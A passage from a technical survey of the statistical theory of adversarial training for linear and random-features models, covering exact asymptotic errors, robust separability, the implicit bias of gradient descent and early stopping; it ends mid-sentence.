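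Shrinking the weights therefore helps most when data are scarce. At $n/d=2$, multiplying the least-squares weights by 0.8 lowers the standard error from 0.50 to 0.45 and the robust error from 1.44 to 1.13. Multiplying them by 0.6 instead leaves the standard error at 0.50 but lowers the robust error to 0.99. At $n/d=10$, even the best multiple lowers the standard error by less than 0.001.

Adversarial training also shrinks the weights, and the exact curves of Javanmard and colleagues are consistent with this. For $n<d$, the standard error falls as the training radius grows from zero to moderate values, and it falls faster the closer $n/d$ is to 1. For $n>d$, the benefit weakens with more data. At $n/d=10$, the standard error barely changes at first as the radius grows, then rises steeply. Tsipras and colleagues saw the same pattern on MNIST.

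For $n<d$, training at any radius below the interpolation threshold gives the minimum-norm interpolator. At fixed $n/d$, this threshold shrinks like $1/\sqrt{\log n}$ because it depends on the largest of $n$ Gaussian quantities. In the limit, every positive radius therefore has an effect, and the curves don't start with a flat stretch.

The peak near $n=d$ is part of a pattern called double descent. As $d$ grows relative to $n$, the standard error falls, rises to a peak where the model begins to interpolate, and then falls again. Javanmard and colleagues found that the peak still occurs under adversarial training but moves to larger $d/n$ as the training radius grows. A model that must also withstand perturbations needs more weights per example before it can fit the training set.

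They also compared the pairs of standard and robust error that adversarial training achieves with the best achievable pairs, for $\|w_0\|_2=\sigma=1$ and a test radius of 0.5. Varying the training radius traces out a curve, and they proved that this curve approaches every point of the optimal one as $n/d$ grows. The training radius needed for a given point depends on the noise and on the weight given to each error, so it need not equal the radius of the expected attack. Simulations with $d=1{,}000$ landed close to the theoretical curves. In that dimension a typical input has length 32, so an attack of length 0.5 is tiny compared with the input but not compared with the score, whose standard deviation is around 1.

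### Two Gaussian classes and robust separability

For two Gaussian classes with means $\pm\mu$ and $\Sigma=I$, the robust error of a linear rule depends on $w\cdot\mu$, the Euclidean norm of $w$ and its dual norm. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi used the min-max theorem to find the limits of these three quantities for decreasing convex losses, such as the logistic loss, under $\ell_p$ attacks with any $p\ge1$. They set the attack radius to $\varepsilon_0$ times the $\ell_p$ norm of $\mu$, because an adversary with $\varepsilon_0=1$ can make the two classes coincide.

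The results differ according to whether the training set is robustly separable, meaning that some $w$ gives every training example a positive robust margin. In the limit this is a matter of $n/d$ alone: below a threshold $\kappa$ the data are almost surely separable, and above it they almost surely are not. With $V=\|\mu\|_2$, the threshold for $\ell_2$ attacks can be written as

$$\frac1\kappa=\min_{0\le s<1}\ \frac{\mathbb E\big[\max\big(0,\ g-V(s-\varepsilon_0)\big)^2\big]}{1-s^2},$$

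where $g$ is a standard Gaussian variable and $s$ is the cosine of the angle between $w$ and $\mu$. A unit vector $w$ at this angle has an average robust margin of $V(s-\varepsilon_0)$, and the numerator measures by how much noisy examples fall short of zero. The denominator measures how much of $w$ is left for directions perpendicular to $\mu$, in which it can fit the noise of the particular training set. Without any difference between the classes or any attack, the formula gives $\kappa=2$, the classical threshold for random labels. With $V=1$ it gives about 3.7 when there is no attack and about 1.5 when $\varepsilon_0=0.5$.

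Under $\ell_2$ attacks, adversarial training does not change standard accuracy in the separable regime. Gradient descent converges in direction to the unit-length weight vector with the largest minimum robust margin. The attack subtracts the same $\varepsilon$ from every margin of a unit-length vector, so the maximiser is the same at every radius. Once the radius is large enough to make the data inseparable, increasing it further brings $\hat w$ closer to the direction of $\mu$, which improves standard accuracy.

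Under $\ell_\infty$ attacks the penalty is $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, which varies among weight vectors of the same Euclidean length, so the chosen direction changes with the radius. In the separable regime, this lowers standard accuracy. Beyond separability, accuracy rises, then falls again past a point that depends on $n/d$. This last decline probably occurs because the robust rule for $\ell_\infty$ attacks drops features whose mean is smaller than the radius, even though they help classify unaltered inputs.

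Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi simulated both cases with 400 inputs and 100 repetitions, and the averages matched the theoretical curves almost exactly. They saw no double descent. Standard accuracy always fell as $d/n$ grew, though at different rates on the two sides of the threshold. They leave open what the best possible combination of standard and robust accuracy is for a given $n/d$, and whether any training method reaches it.

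Taheri, Pedarsani and Thrampoulidis (2020), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, obtained similar results at about the same time. They added a ridge penalty to the training loss and covered a second kind of data, in which a possibly noisy linear rule labels each input. For $\ell_\infty$ attacks, the solution to a minimax problem over eight numbers determines the robust error. The predicted errors closely matched simulations that used the hinge loss and 200 inputs.

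In their plots for two Gaussian classes, both errors fall as $n/d$ grows, with a second sharp drop just beyond the separability threshold. The robust error approaches that of the robust Bayes classifier. For $\ell_2$ attacks, they proved this convergence when the training and test radii are both at most $\|\mu\|_2$, even if the radii differ. So the training radius hardly matters for this problem when data are plentiful. In regression, by contrast, the wrong radius gives weights of the wrong length however large $n/d$ is.

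### Features that can be defended at no cost

In both classification papers, the adversary can perturb every feature equally, apart from the shape of the norm ball. *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training* (Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues, 2024) makes some features easier to attack than others. The perturbation must satisfy $\delta^\top\Sigma_v^{-1}\delta\le\varepsilon^2$, so the adversary can move features with a large entry in $\Sigma_v$ further. The dual norm is $\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma_vw}$. The trainer may defend against perturbations from a set with a different shape, given by $\Sigma_\delta$, and adds a ridge penalty to any decreasing convex loss.

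The inputs are Gaussian with mean zero, and the labels come from a linear rule with weights $w_0$, with optional noise. If the inputs are uncorrelated with equal variances and the labels have no noise, the standard error is $\vartheta/\pi$, where $\vartheta$ is the angle between the model's weights $\hat w$ and $w_0$, because the two rules assign different labels to exactly the inputs between their boundaries. The robust error is the standard error plus a boundary error, the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly but the adversary can push across its boundary. In the general case, a system of eight equations gives the overlap of $\hat w$ with $w_0$ and the variance of the model's score, which determine the standard error. The boundary error also depends on the norm $\sqrt{\hat w^\top\Sigma_v\hat w}$.

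To see which features are worth defending, Tanner and colleagues divide them into blocks whose features share the same variance, exposure to attack, level of defence and importance for the label. They call a feature useful if it correlates with the label, and robust if it still does after the worst allowed perturbation. With a single block, all forms of adversarial training perform the same when $n/d$ is large. The choice of defence matters once features differ, because defending some directions reduces standard accuracy while defending others does not. They also find that defending non-robust features helps under conditions they specify, and that protecting all features uniformly works well.

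The penalty outside the loss is a separate choice. Taheri and colleagues use ridge whatever the attack, as do Tanner and colleagues. *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training* (2024) studies the choice of penalty in the same high-dimensional limit. In *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026) cite its results to support regularising with the norm dual to the attack, which is $\ell_1$ for $\ell_\infty$ attacks and $\ell_2$ for $\ell_2$ attacks. Awasthi and colleagues gave the same advice based on complexity bounds, whereas exact asymptotics describe the classifier that training returns.

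### More parameters than examples

In ordinary training, large models that interpolate noisy data, meaning they fit it perfectly, often still predict well, but interpolation seems to do more harm to robust error. Donhauser and colleagues proved in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* (2021) that avoiding interpolation can lower the robust error in linear regression and linear classification. Hassani and Javanmard, in *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training* (2022), credit them with the first theoretical result on robust overfitting.

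The regression formula shows how this can happen without noise. With $\sigma=0$, $\|w_0\|_2=1$, $n/d=0.5$ and $\varepsilon=0.5$, the minimum-norm interpolator has a standard error of 0.50 and a robust error of 1.02, slightly worse than predicting zero. If its weights are halved, it no longer fits the noiseless targets exactly and its standard error rises to 0.63, but its robust error falls to 0.88. Since there is no noise to fit, the drop in robust error comes entirely from the smaller weight norm.

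In a linear model the number of weights equals the number of inputs, so nobody can change one without the other. Hassani and Javanmard separate them with a random features model, a network with one hidden layer whose first-layer weights are random and stay fixed:

$$f(x)=\sum_{j=1}^N\theta_j\,\phi(a_j\cdot x).$$

Here $\phi$ is a nonlinear function, the $a_j$ are random unit vectors, and training fits only the $N$ output weights $\theta_j$. The true relation between $x$ and $y$ is still linear with noise. The adversary perturbs $x$ within an $\ell_2$ ball, and $N$, $n$ and $d$ all grow in proportion.

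The model is not linear in its input, so the closed form no longer applies. Hassani and Javanmard derive an asymptotically exact formula for the worst perturbation. They then prove that the robust error equals that of a linear model whose Gaussian features have the same correlations, and apply the min-max theorem to that model.

Without an attack, the error curve shows the usual double descent and is lowest at infinite $N/n$. With an attack of $\varepsilon\le0.5$ in a noiseless problem with $n/d=3$, the robust error is lowest at a finite $N/n$ above 1, and adding features beyond that makes the model less robust. With a weak attack of $\varepsilon=0.1$ and plentiful data ($n/d$ of 100 or more), at some noise level the robust error rises over the whole range of $N/n$. Simulations with $d=100$ and $n=300$ match the theory closely.

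For $\varepsilon\ge1$ at $n/d=3$, they found that the adversarially trained model is worse at every $N/n$ than a model that always predicts zero. A ridge penalty tuned for robust error would prevent this, because a large enough penalty brings the trained model arbitrarily close to the zero predictor. This part of the curse therefore comes from how the model is trained as well as its size.

Other theorists have argued the opposite, that robustness requires overparametrisation. Their theorems show that a network that interpolates noisy data can be smooth only if it has many more parameters than interpolation alone requires. Hassani and Javanmard reply that a robust model need not interpolate, since a smaller model can miss some training targets and still change slowly with its input.

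### Attacks that leave the true label alone

The robust error counts a prediction as wrong if it differs from the label of the original input, even when the perturbation changes the true label. For data whose labels come from a linear rule with weights $w_0$, Vilucchio and colleagues separate such perturbations from consistent ones, which leave the true score $w_0\cdot x$ unchanged and are therefore perpendicular to $w_0$. The consistent robust error counts an input as an error if the model is wrong on it, either unperturbed or after some consistent perturbation within the radius.

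For an $\ell_2$ attack, a perturbation perpendicular to $w_0$ changes the model's output only through the part of $\hat w$ that is also perpendicular to $w_0$. This part has length $\sqrt{1-c^2}\,\|\hat w\|_2$, where $c$ is the cosine of the angle between $\hat w$ and $w_0$. When the labels have no noise, the consistent robust error at radius $\varepsilon$ therefore equals the ordinary robust error at the smaller radius $\sqrt{1-c^2}\,\varepsilon$. For attacks in other norms, the factor $\sqrt{1-c^2}$ is replaced by the distance from $\hat w$ to the line spanned by $w_0$, measured in the dual norm, divided by the dual norm of $\hat w$.

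With independent standard Gaussian inputs, noiseless labels and an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5, the errors are as follows.

| Cosine $c$ | Standard error | Consistent robust error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 38% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 34% | 44% |
| 0 | 50% | 69% | 69% |

The first row is a classifier that matches the true rule exactly. Its robust error is 38% because that share of inputs lies within 0.5 of the true boundary, and each of these inputs changes its true label when the adversary moves it across. Minimising robust error can even favour a less accurate rule. A rule that predicts $+1$ only when the true score, scaled to variance 1, exceeds 0.5 mislabels 19% of unaltered inputs, but its robust error is 34%, lower than the correct rule's. No attack can push a negative input past the new threshold, and the errors this avoids outnumber the ones the rule adds on positive inputs.

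A high robust error in such a model therefore does not necessarily mean that training failed, and part of the trade-off between standard and robust error comes from counting attacks that change the correct answer. However, Vilucchio and colleagues use a strict definition that also excludes perturbations that change the true score but not the label, so the share of inputs open to label-preserving attacks lies between the consistent and the ordinary robust error. The distinction also requires a true label for every perturbed input. People can provide one for most images, but in a mixture of two overlapping Gaussian classes the input does not determine the label.

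In the proportional regime, Vilucchio and colleagues derive both robust errors from the length of $\hat w$ and its overlap with $w_0$. The two errors start out equal when there is little data, because $\hat w$ is then nearly perpendicular to $w_0$. Both fall as $n/d$ grows, and the consistent error falls faster. If $w_0$ can be any vector, the consistent error stays above zero at every finite $n/d$, since even the best estimator cannot recover the direction of $w_0$ exactly. If $w_0$ is sparse or its entries come from a discrete set, an estimator may recover it exactly once $n/d$ passes a critical value.

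Simulations with $d=500$ agree well with these formulas. In the plotted example, consistent $\ell_2$ attacks flip half of the labels at a radius of about $1/\sqrt d$ times the length of a typical input, or 4.5% of its length when $d=500$.

They also revisit overparametrisation, using data in which the label depends on $d$ hidden variables and the learner sees $p$ noisy features of them. The adversary perturbs the hidden variables. When they tune the ridge penalty and the training radius for the best result, the ordinary robust error stays roughly constant or rises slightly as $p/n$ grows over the range they plot, while the consistent robust error falls. For extremely large $p/n$, they prove that the consistent robust error rises again. So whether extra features help depends on which error one measures and how many features there already are. Tuning probably explains part of the difference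 between these results and the steep increases that Hassani and Javanmard found.

### What depends on Gaussian inputs

These results use the assumption of Gaussian inputs twice. The min-max theorem requires a Gaussian matrix $X$ to predict which weights training finds, and the error formulas require a Gaussian score $w\cdot x$ to calculate how well those weights perform. Tanner and colleagues use approximate message passing, an iterative algorithm whose behaviour in high dimension can be described by a few numbers, but they also assume Gaussian inputs.

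Universality results extend exact curves to other distributions by showing that only the means and correlations of the inputs matter in the limit. Hassani and Javanmard prove such a result for random features, which are individually far from Gaussian. For linear classification, the proofs by Taheri and colleagues assume Gaussian inputs, but their experiments suggest that the same curves hold for sub-Gaussian inputs, whose large values are at least as rare as those of a Gaussian.

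One condition behind such results is that no small group of input entries dominates the score, so that the score is a sum of many small contributions and approximately Gaussian. Suppose every input entry is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability and the correct rule uses only the first entry. The score is then always at distance 1 from the boundary, so an $\ell_2$ attack of radius 0.5 never succeeds and the robust error is 0%, compared with 38% in the Gaussian calculation. If the rule instead spreads its weight evenly over thousands of entries, the score is close to Gaussian and the robust error is close to 38%.

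The extension to networks does not cover those that learn their own features, because the first layer of a random features model is fixed. Vilucchio and colleagues trained both layers of a two-layer network on their synthetic data and saw the same qualitative trends as $p/n$ grew, but they have no exact formula for this case.

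## Which linear model gradient training reaches

The exact error curves describe the weights that training should end with. On a robustly separable training set, however, the adversarial logistic loss has no minimiser and falls towards zero along many directions. These directions can have different robust errors on new data, so the result depends on which one the optimiser follows. An optimiser's implicit bias is its tendency to reach one solution among the many that fit the training data equally well, although no term in the loss favours it.

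Two linear classifiers can both be correct on a training set under attack and still disagree on new examples. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (Feng and Paudice, 2026) gives a training set with two examples, $(1/2,\,1/4)$ and $(1/2,\,1/2)$, both with label $+1$. The directions $(1,0)$ and $(0.89,\,0.45)$ both classify them correctly under an $\ell_\infty$ attack of radius 0.25. Under the same attack, only $(1,0)$ correctly classifies a new positive example at $(0.4,\,-0.1)$, and only $(0.89,\,0.45)$ correctly classifies one at $(0.2,\,0.5)$.

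### The direction under attack

Li, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, worked out which direction gradient descent takes. They used the exponential loss, whose long-run behaviour matches that of the logistic loss. The attack subtracts $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$ from every margin, so the adversarial training loss is simply $e^{\varepsilon\|w\|_*}$ times the ordinary one. Let

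$$\gamma=\max_{w\ne0}\ \min_i\ \frac{y_i(w\cdot x_i)}{\|w\|_*}$$

be the largest distance, in the attack's norm, that a linear boundary can keep from every training example. If $\varepsilon>\gamma$, no linear classifier withstands the attack on the whole training set, and the loss has a finite minimiser. Li and colleagues show that this minimiser also minimises the ordinary loss plus $\lambda\|w\|_*$ for some $\lambda$. If $\varepsilon<\gamma$, the training set is robustly separable, and the weights grow without limit.

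Each gradient step adds a weighted sum of the perturbed examples to $w$, with weights that fall exponentially in the robust margins. As the margins grow, only the examples with the smallest robust margin still matter. The direction of $w$ then approaches the solution of

$$\min_w\ \tfrac12\|w\|_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i(w\cdot x_i)-\varepsilon\|w\|_*\ge1\ \text{ for every } i.$$

Gradient training reaches the $\ell_2$ maximum-margin classifier for the training set with each point replaced by its full perturbation ball. Under an $\ell_2$ attack, this is the ordinary maximum-margin classifier at every radius below $\gamma$. Under an $\ell_\infty$ attack, it has the same direction as the vector that minimises $\|w\|_2+\kappa\|w\|_1$ subject to $y_i(w\cdot x_i)\ge1$. The coefficient $\kappa$ grows with $\varepsilon$, and so does the attack's influence on the direction.

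For the two-point training set, the ordinary maximum-margin direction is $(0.89,\,0.45)$. An $\ell_2$ attack of any radius below 0.56 leaves this direction unchanged, but an $\ell_\infty$ attack rotates it.

| $\ell_\infty$ radius | Limit of adversarial training | Its smallest robust margin | Smallest robust margin of (0.89, 0.45) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.89, 0.45) | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 0.125 | (0.95, 0.32) | 0.40 | 0.39 |
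| 0.25 | (1, 0) | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| 0.45 | (1, 0) | 0.05 | −0.05 |

The example $(1/2,\,1/4)$ determines the direction of the weights. The attack reduces both of its entries by $\varepsilon$, and the weights point in the direction of the reduced example, so the second weight reaches zero at $\varepsilon=0.25$. At $\varepsilon=0.45$, ordinary training gives a classifier that fails under attack even on a training example, although a robust classifier exists.

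### How fast training gets there

Ordinary gradient descent also approaches the $\ell_2$ maximum-margin classifier, so adversarial training against $\ell_2$ attacks can only change the speed of convergence. Charles, Wright and colleagues counted the steps until every training example is at least $\varepsilon$ from the boundary in *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (2019).

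Their argument is easiest to follow for the perceptron, an old algorithm that updates its weights only on examples it gets wrong. The adversarial version picks an example whose robust margin is zero or less and adds $y\,x-\varepsilon w/\|w\|_2$ to $w$. Let $u$ be the unit-length maximum-margin vector, and suppose no input is longer than 1. Each update raises $w\cdot u$ by at least $\gamma-\varepsilon$ and raises $\|w\|_2^2$ by at most $(1+\varepsilon)^2$. After $T$ updates from zero weights,

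$$T(\gamma-\varepsilon)\ \le\ w\cdot u\ \le\ \|w\|_2\ \le\ \sqrt T\,(1+\varepsilon),\qquad\text{so}\qquad T\le\Big(\frac{1+\varepsilon}{\gamma-\varepsilon}\Big)^2.$$

For logistic regression with a small constant step size $\eta$, Charles and colleagues proved that the adversarial training loss after $t$ steps is at most of order

$$\frac{\log^2 t}{\eta\,t\,(\gamma-\varepsilon)^2}.$$

Once this loss is below $(\log 2)/n$, every robust margin is positive, because a single example with a robust margin of zero or less would contribute at least that much. The required number of steps is therefore polynomial in $n$ and $1/(\gamma-\varepsilon)$.

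Ordinary gradient descent can take exponentially longer than adversarial training. Suppose the only training example is $(1,0)$ with label $+1$, and the weights start at $(0,10)$. The ordinary gradient never changes the second weight, and the first grows only like $\log t$. For the boundary to be 0.9 away from the example, the first weight must reach 20.6, which takes about 900 million steps of size 1. Adversarial training with $\varepsilon=0.9$ also shrinks the second weight, and reaches the same distance in roughly 300 steps of size 0.046. For a start at $(0,c)$, Charles and colleagues state that ordinary training needs at least $e^{c/(1-\varepsilon)}$ steps. This exponent is too large, since nine steps are enough for $c=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.9$. The correct number is about $e^{c\varepsilon/\sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2}}$, which is still exponential in $c$.

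Training on perturbed examples without gradient steps does not guarantee this speed. Charles and colleagues considered a learner that, after each round of attacks, switches to an arbitrary linear classifier that fits all original and perturbed examples so far. In the worst case, it needs a number of rounds exponential in $d$, because each round rules out only classifiers close to the current one, and in high dimensions exponentially many classifiers can be far from each other.

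Li and colleagues measured how fast the direction of $w$ converges. Under an $\ell_2$ attack, the part of $w$ perpendicular to the maximum-margin direction stays bounded, while the length of $w$ grows at least like $(\log t)/(\gamma-\varepsilon)$. In ordinary training, where $\varepsilon=0$, the angle between $w$ and the maximum-margin direction therefore shrinks only like $1/\log t$. When $\varepsilon$ is close to $\gamma$, each unit of length adds little to the robust margin, so the weights must grow much longer to reduce the loss. If $\varepsilon$ is chosen for a run of $T$ steps so that $\gamma-\varepsilon$ is of order $\sqrt{(\log T)/T}$, one minus the cosine of the angle is at most of order $(\log T)/\sqrt T$. The loss on unperturbed examples falls almost like $e^{-\sqrt T}$, compared with $1/T$ for ordinary training.

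Choosing $\varepsilon$ this way requires knowing $\gamma$ and the number of steps in advance. At a fixed radius the guarantee is still logarithmic, with a better constant. For $\ell_\infty$ attacks, Li and colleagues prove only the slow rate, with one minus the cosine of order $(\log n)/\log t$. In their experiment on four points with $\varepsilon=0.95\gamma$, $\ell_2$ adversarial training converged far faster than ordinary training. That dataset can't show how the attack changes the limit direction, which is $(0,1)$ with either norm.

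### Large step sizes

The guarantee of Li and colleagues for $\ell_\infty$ attacks requires step sizes that shrink exponentially in $\sqrt d$, which nobody uses in practice. Feng and Paudice proved that gradient descent on the logistic loss approaches the same direction with any constant step size. They also showed that the distance between the unit-length weight vector and its limit is at most of order $(\log\log t)/\log t$, improving on the earlier rate of $1/\sqrt{\log t}$. On the two-point training set at $\varepsilon=0.25$, the ratio of this distance to $(\log\log t)/\log t$ tends to 1, so no better rate holds in general. Convergence is still slow, since $(\log\log t)/\log t$ is 0.19 after a million steps.

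Large steps do not speed up adversarial training as they can ordinary training. For ordinary logistic regression, earlier work showed that a step size proportional to the planned number of steps $T$ reduces the loss to about $1/T^2$. The loss may go up and down at first, but eventually it only falls. Feng and Paudice proved that neither result holds for $\ell_\infty$ adversarial training. For any radius below 2 and any sufficiently large $T$, there is a robustly separable training set on which the loss after $T$ steps is above a fixed positive constant, whatever the constant step size. If training continues forever, the loss rises infinitely often.

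The construction uses a training set with one example, whose first entry is 2 and whose other $16T^4$ entries equal $1/(4T^2)$. The adversary can reverse the sign of each small entry, so the best weight for each is zero. Gradient descent keeps overshooting zero, much as in the one-dimensional Gaussian problem of Hayes. Each overshoot is small, but together they make $\|w\|_1$ so large that the attack's penalty exceeds the first entry's contribution to the margin. A larger step size increases the penalty and this contribution in proportion. On any one training set, the loss eventually falls like $1/t$, up to logarithmic factors. The construction rules out a guarantee that ignores the dimension, but it is weak evidence about ordinary problems because it needs 1.6 billion input entries for $T=100$.

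Feng and Paudice also studied sharpness in neural networks. Sharpness is the largest eigenvalue of the loss's second-derivative matrix with respect to the weights, and they computed it with the adversarial examples held fixed. On a quadratic loss, gradient descent with step size $\eta$ is stable only if the sharpness is below $2/\eta$. In ordinary full-batch training of networks, sharpness typically rises to about $2/\eta$ and stays near that value, a pattern known as the edge of stability. In adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with four kinds of network, sharpness rose at first, then oscillated with a downward trend. Small random perturbations did not have this effect.

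The theoretical support comes from a toy model with two weights, and no theorem covers the networks. In the toy model, the sharpness ends at order $\eta+\varepsilon^2$ with an attack and close to $2/\eta$ without one.

### When the optimiser does not match the attack

Gradient descent involves the $\ell_2$ norm because its step length is measured in that norm. Steepest descent generalises it to other $\ell_r$ norms by stepping in the direction that lowers the loss fastest among steps of the same $\ell_r$ length. With $r=1$ this is coordinate descent, which changes only the weight with the largest gradient entry. With $r=\infty$ it is sign descent, which changes every weight by the same amount.

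Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues (2024), in *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization*, proved that on robustly separable data, adversarial training by steepest descent with infinitesimal steps approaches the direction that maximises

$$\min_i\ \frac{y_i(w\cdot x_i)-\varepsilon\|w\|_*}{\|w\|_r}.$$

If $\|w\|_r$ is the dual norm of the attack, the second term is the constant $-\varepsilon$, so the limit does not depend on the radius. Coordinate descent meets this condition for $\ell_\infty$ attacks. On the two-point training set, it approaches $(1,0)$ at every radius, including zero. When $\varepsilon$ reaches the largest value at which the data are separable, all choices of $r$ give the same classifier.

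Whether the match lowers robust error depends on the data. Tsilivis and colleagues bound the robust error of the two maximum-margin solutions by extending the complexity bounds of Yin and colleagues and of Awasthi and colleagues. They assume that some weight vector labels all data robustly, and that the non-zero entries of inputs and weights have size around 1. A $k$-sparse vector has about $k$ non-zero entries, and a dense one has about $d$. Under $\ell_\infty$ attacks, the main terms of the bounds, each divided by $\sqrt n$, are:

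| True weights | Inputs | $\ell_1$ solution | $\ell_2$ solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| dense | dense | $d\sqrt{\log d}+\varepsilon d$ | $d+\varepsilon d$ |
| $k$-sparse | dense | $k\sqrt{\log d}+\varepsilon k$ | $\sqrt{kd}+\varepsilon\sqrt{kd}$ |
| dense | $k$-sparse | $d\sqrt{\log d}+\varepsilon d$ | $\sqrt{kd}+\varepsilon d$ |
| $k$-sparse | $k$-sparse | $k\sqrt{\log d}+\varepsilon k$ | $k+\varepsilon\sqrt{kd}$ |

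When the weights and inputs are both sparse, the $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ solutions have similar bounds without an attack. But with $k=10$ and $d=10{,}000$, the attack adds $10\varepsilon$ to the $\ell_1$ bound and $316\varepsilon$ to the $\ell_2$ bound. When the weights are dense and the inputs are sparse, the $\ell_2$ solution has the better bound even under the $\ell_\infty$ attack.

In simulations with linear models, Tsilivis and colleagues first found the largest radius at which each training set was separable, then trained at fractions of that radius. With four non-zero true weights and dense inputs, coordinate descent generalised better than gradient descent without an attack, and its advantage grew under attack. With dense weights and dense inputs, the two methods did about equally well without an attack, but under attack with few training examples their robust generalisation gaps differed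 by more than 20 percentage points. Both methods can fit these training sets completely under attack, so this is essentially a difference in robust error. The bounds for the two methods are about equal in this case, so they did not predict the difference. When the weights were dense and the inputs very sparse, coordinate descent had no advantage.

Rewriting the model can have the same effect as changing the optimiser. A diagonal linear network sets each weight to $w_j=a_j^2-b_j^2$ and trains $a$ and $b$ by gradient descent. It can represent the same functions as an ordinary linear model, but the smallest value of $\|a\|_2^2+\|b\|_2^2$ that produces a given $w$ is $\|w\|_1$, so a bias towards small $\|a\|_2^2+\|b\|_2^2$ becomes a bias towards small $\|w\|_1$. In the simulations, these networks generalised much like linear models trained by coordinate descent. The proof shows only that training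 converges to a point satisfying the first-order conditions for minimising the $\ell_1$ norm, which might not be the minimum.

The rule for linear models does not carry over directly to networks. In a linear model, sign descent favours weights with a small $\ell_\infty$ norm, which is the wrong norm for $\ell_\infty$ attacks. But Tsilivis and colleagues found that sign descent did better when they trained networks with one hidden layer to tell 2s from 7s in MNIST under $\ell_\infty$ attacks of radius 0.2. Both sign descent and gradient descent reached 100% robust training accuracy, but sign descent was 4.11 points better on test images. With convolutional networks, gradient descent did better, and the difference grew with larger radii and fewer examples.

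### Noisy labels

Mislabelled examples often make the training set inseparable. Gradient descent can then reach the minimiser of the adversarial logistic loss, but this minimiser may have a high robust error. Suppose inputs have one dimension, 95% of examples have $yx=1$, and the other 5% are mislabelled and have $yx=-30$. Any positive weight gives a robust error of 5% if the radius is below 1. But the loss keeps growing with the size of a mistake, so the few distant examples outweigh the rest. For any radius below 0.55, the minimiser has a negative weight and a robust error of 95%. This failure comes from using a convex loss in place of the error rate, not from the optimiser.

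### Stopping early in regression

In regression, the path that gradient descent takes matters as well as its end point. Scetbon and Dohmatob (2023), in *Robust Linear Regression*, proved that gradient descent on ordinary squared loss, with no perturbed examples, comes within a constant factor of the lowest possible robust error under Euclidean attacks if it stops at the right time.

A short calculation for Gaussian inputs and unlimited data explains this. Xing and colleagues showed that the weights that minimise the robust error under an $\ell_2$ attack are a ridge solution. Along an eigenvector of $\Sigma$ with eigenvalue $s$, ridge regression with penalty $\lambda$ keeps a share $s/(s+\lambda)$ of the true weights. Gradient descent from zero with small steps of size $\eta$ recovers a share of about $1-e^{-\eta ts}$ after $t$ steps. If training stops at $t=1/(\eta\lambda)$, this share is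 between 1 and 1.3 times the ridge share. The stopped model therefore has no higher standard error than the ridge solution, and its weight vector is at most 1.3 times as long. Each term in the robust error is then at most $1.3^2$ times its value for the ridge solution, so the robust error is less than 1.7 times the minimum.

The argument fails if the adversary can move some features much further than others. Take two uncorrelated features with variance 1, true weights $(1,\,0.1)$ and no noise. Suppose the adversary can barely move the first feature but can change the second by up to 100. Ignoring the second feature gives a robust error of about 0.01. Gradient descent from zero keeps the weights in the ratio 10 to 1, and its robust error is at least 1.01, the error from predicting zero, no matter when it stops. Scetbon and Dohmatob prove that early stopping can be arbitrarily far from optimal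 under Mahalanobis attacks, which limit perturbations to an ellipsoid, as in this example.

Their remedy is to transform the data to suit the attack, which amounts to giving each feature its own learning rate. In the example, a much lower rate for the second feature lets training stop after the model has learned the first weight but before it has learned the second. For other norms, a suitable transformation can be hard to find, so they propose a tractable estimator whose robust error is at most 1.1124 times the minimum when the data distribution is known.

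The $\ell_\infty$ norm can cause the same problem even though it treats all features alike. Let one true weight be 1 and 10,000 others be 0.001, with $\Sigma=I$, no noise and $\varepsilon=0.1$. A model that keeps only the large weight has a robust error of 0.036, but the error under gradient descent never falls below 0.97.

Whether gradient descent needs to stop early depends on the feature covariance $\Sigma$. In *Robust Linear Regression*, a second paper with this main title, Dohmatob and Scetbon (2023) asked how robust an accurate linear model can be. They let the $k$-th eigenvalue of $\Sigma$ scale as $k^{-\beta}$, with $\beta>1$, and the squared coordinate of $w_0$ along its eigenvector scale as $k^{-a}$. If $a>1$, the length of $w_0$ stays bounded as $d$ grows and $w_0$ is nearly optimal against small $\ell_2$ attacks, so gradient descent can run to convergence.

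If $a\le1$, the length of $w_0$ grows without limit, because $w_0$ has large weights in many directions where the data have almost no variance. These directions hardly affect predictions on unaltered inputs, but the adversary can use them. Take $\beta=2$, $a=1/2$, no noise and an attack of length 0.01, which is small compared with a typical input, whose length is of order 1. The lowest robust error is then of order 0.001, but any model whose standard error is below about $10^{-12}$ has a robust error of order 1. Gradient descent fits the high-variance directions first, so it passes near the robust solution and then becomes less robust as it becomes more accurate.

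### The error during stochastic gradient descent

In practice, training takes gradient steps on a few examples at a time. *Homogenization of ℓ₂-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (Sabelli, 2026) derives equations for the error during such training when each step uses one new example and $d$ is large. The inputs come from a mixture of two Gaussian classes, and the results cover least squares and logistic regression under $\ell_2$ attacks.

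Least squares with a single Gaussian class shows how the equations arise. Write $v^2$ for the standard error with target noise included, $\rho=\|w\|_2$ and $c_0=\sqrt{2/\pi}$. Averaged over a new example, the gradient of half the worst-case squared loss is

$$A\,\Sigma(w-w_0)+B\,w,\qquad A=1+\frac{c_0\varepsilon\rho}{v},\qquad B=\varepsilon^2+\frac{c_0\varepsilon v}{\rho}.$$

This is the gradient of ridge regression with a learning rate and a penalty that both change with the ratio $\rho/v$. Sabelli proves an equivalence of this kind for all of training, up to constants that do not depend on $d$.

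Let each step have size $\eta/d$, and let one unit of time be $d$ steps. In high dimension the randomness of individual steps averages out. With $\Sigma=I$, only $\rho^2$ and the overlap $m=w\cdot w_0$ are needed to follow the error, and they obey

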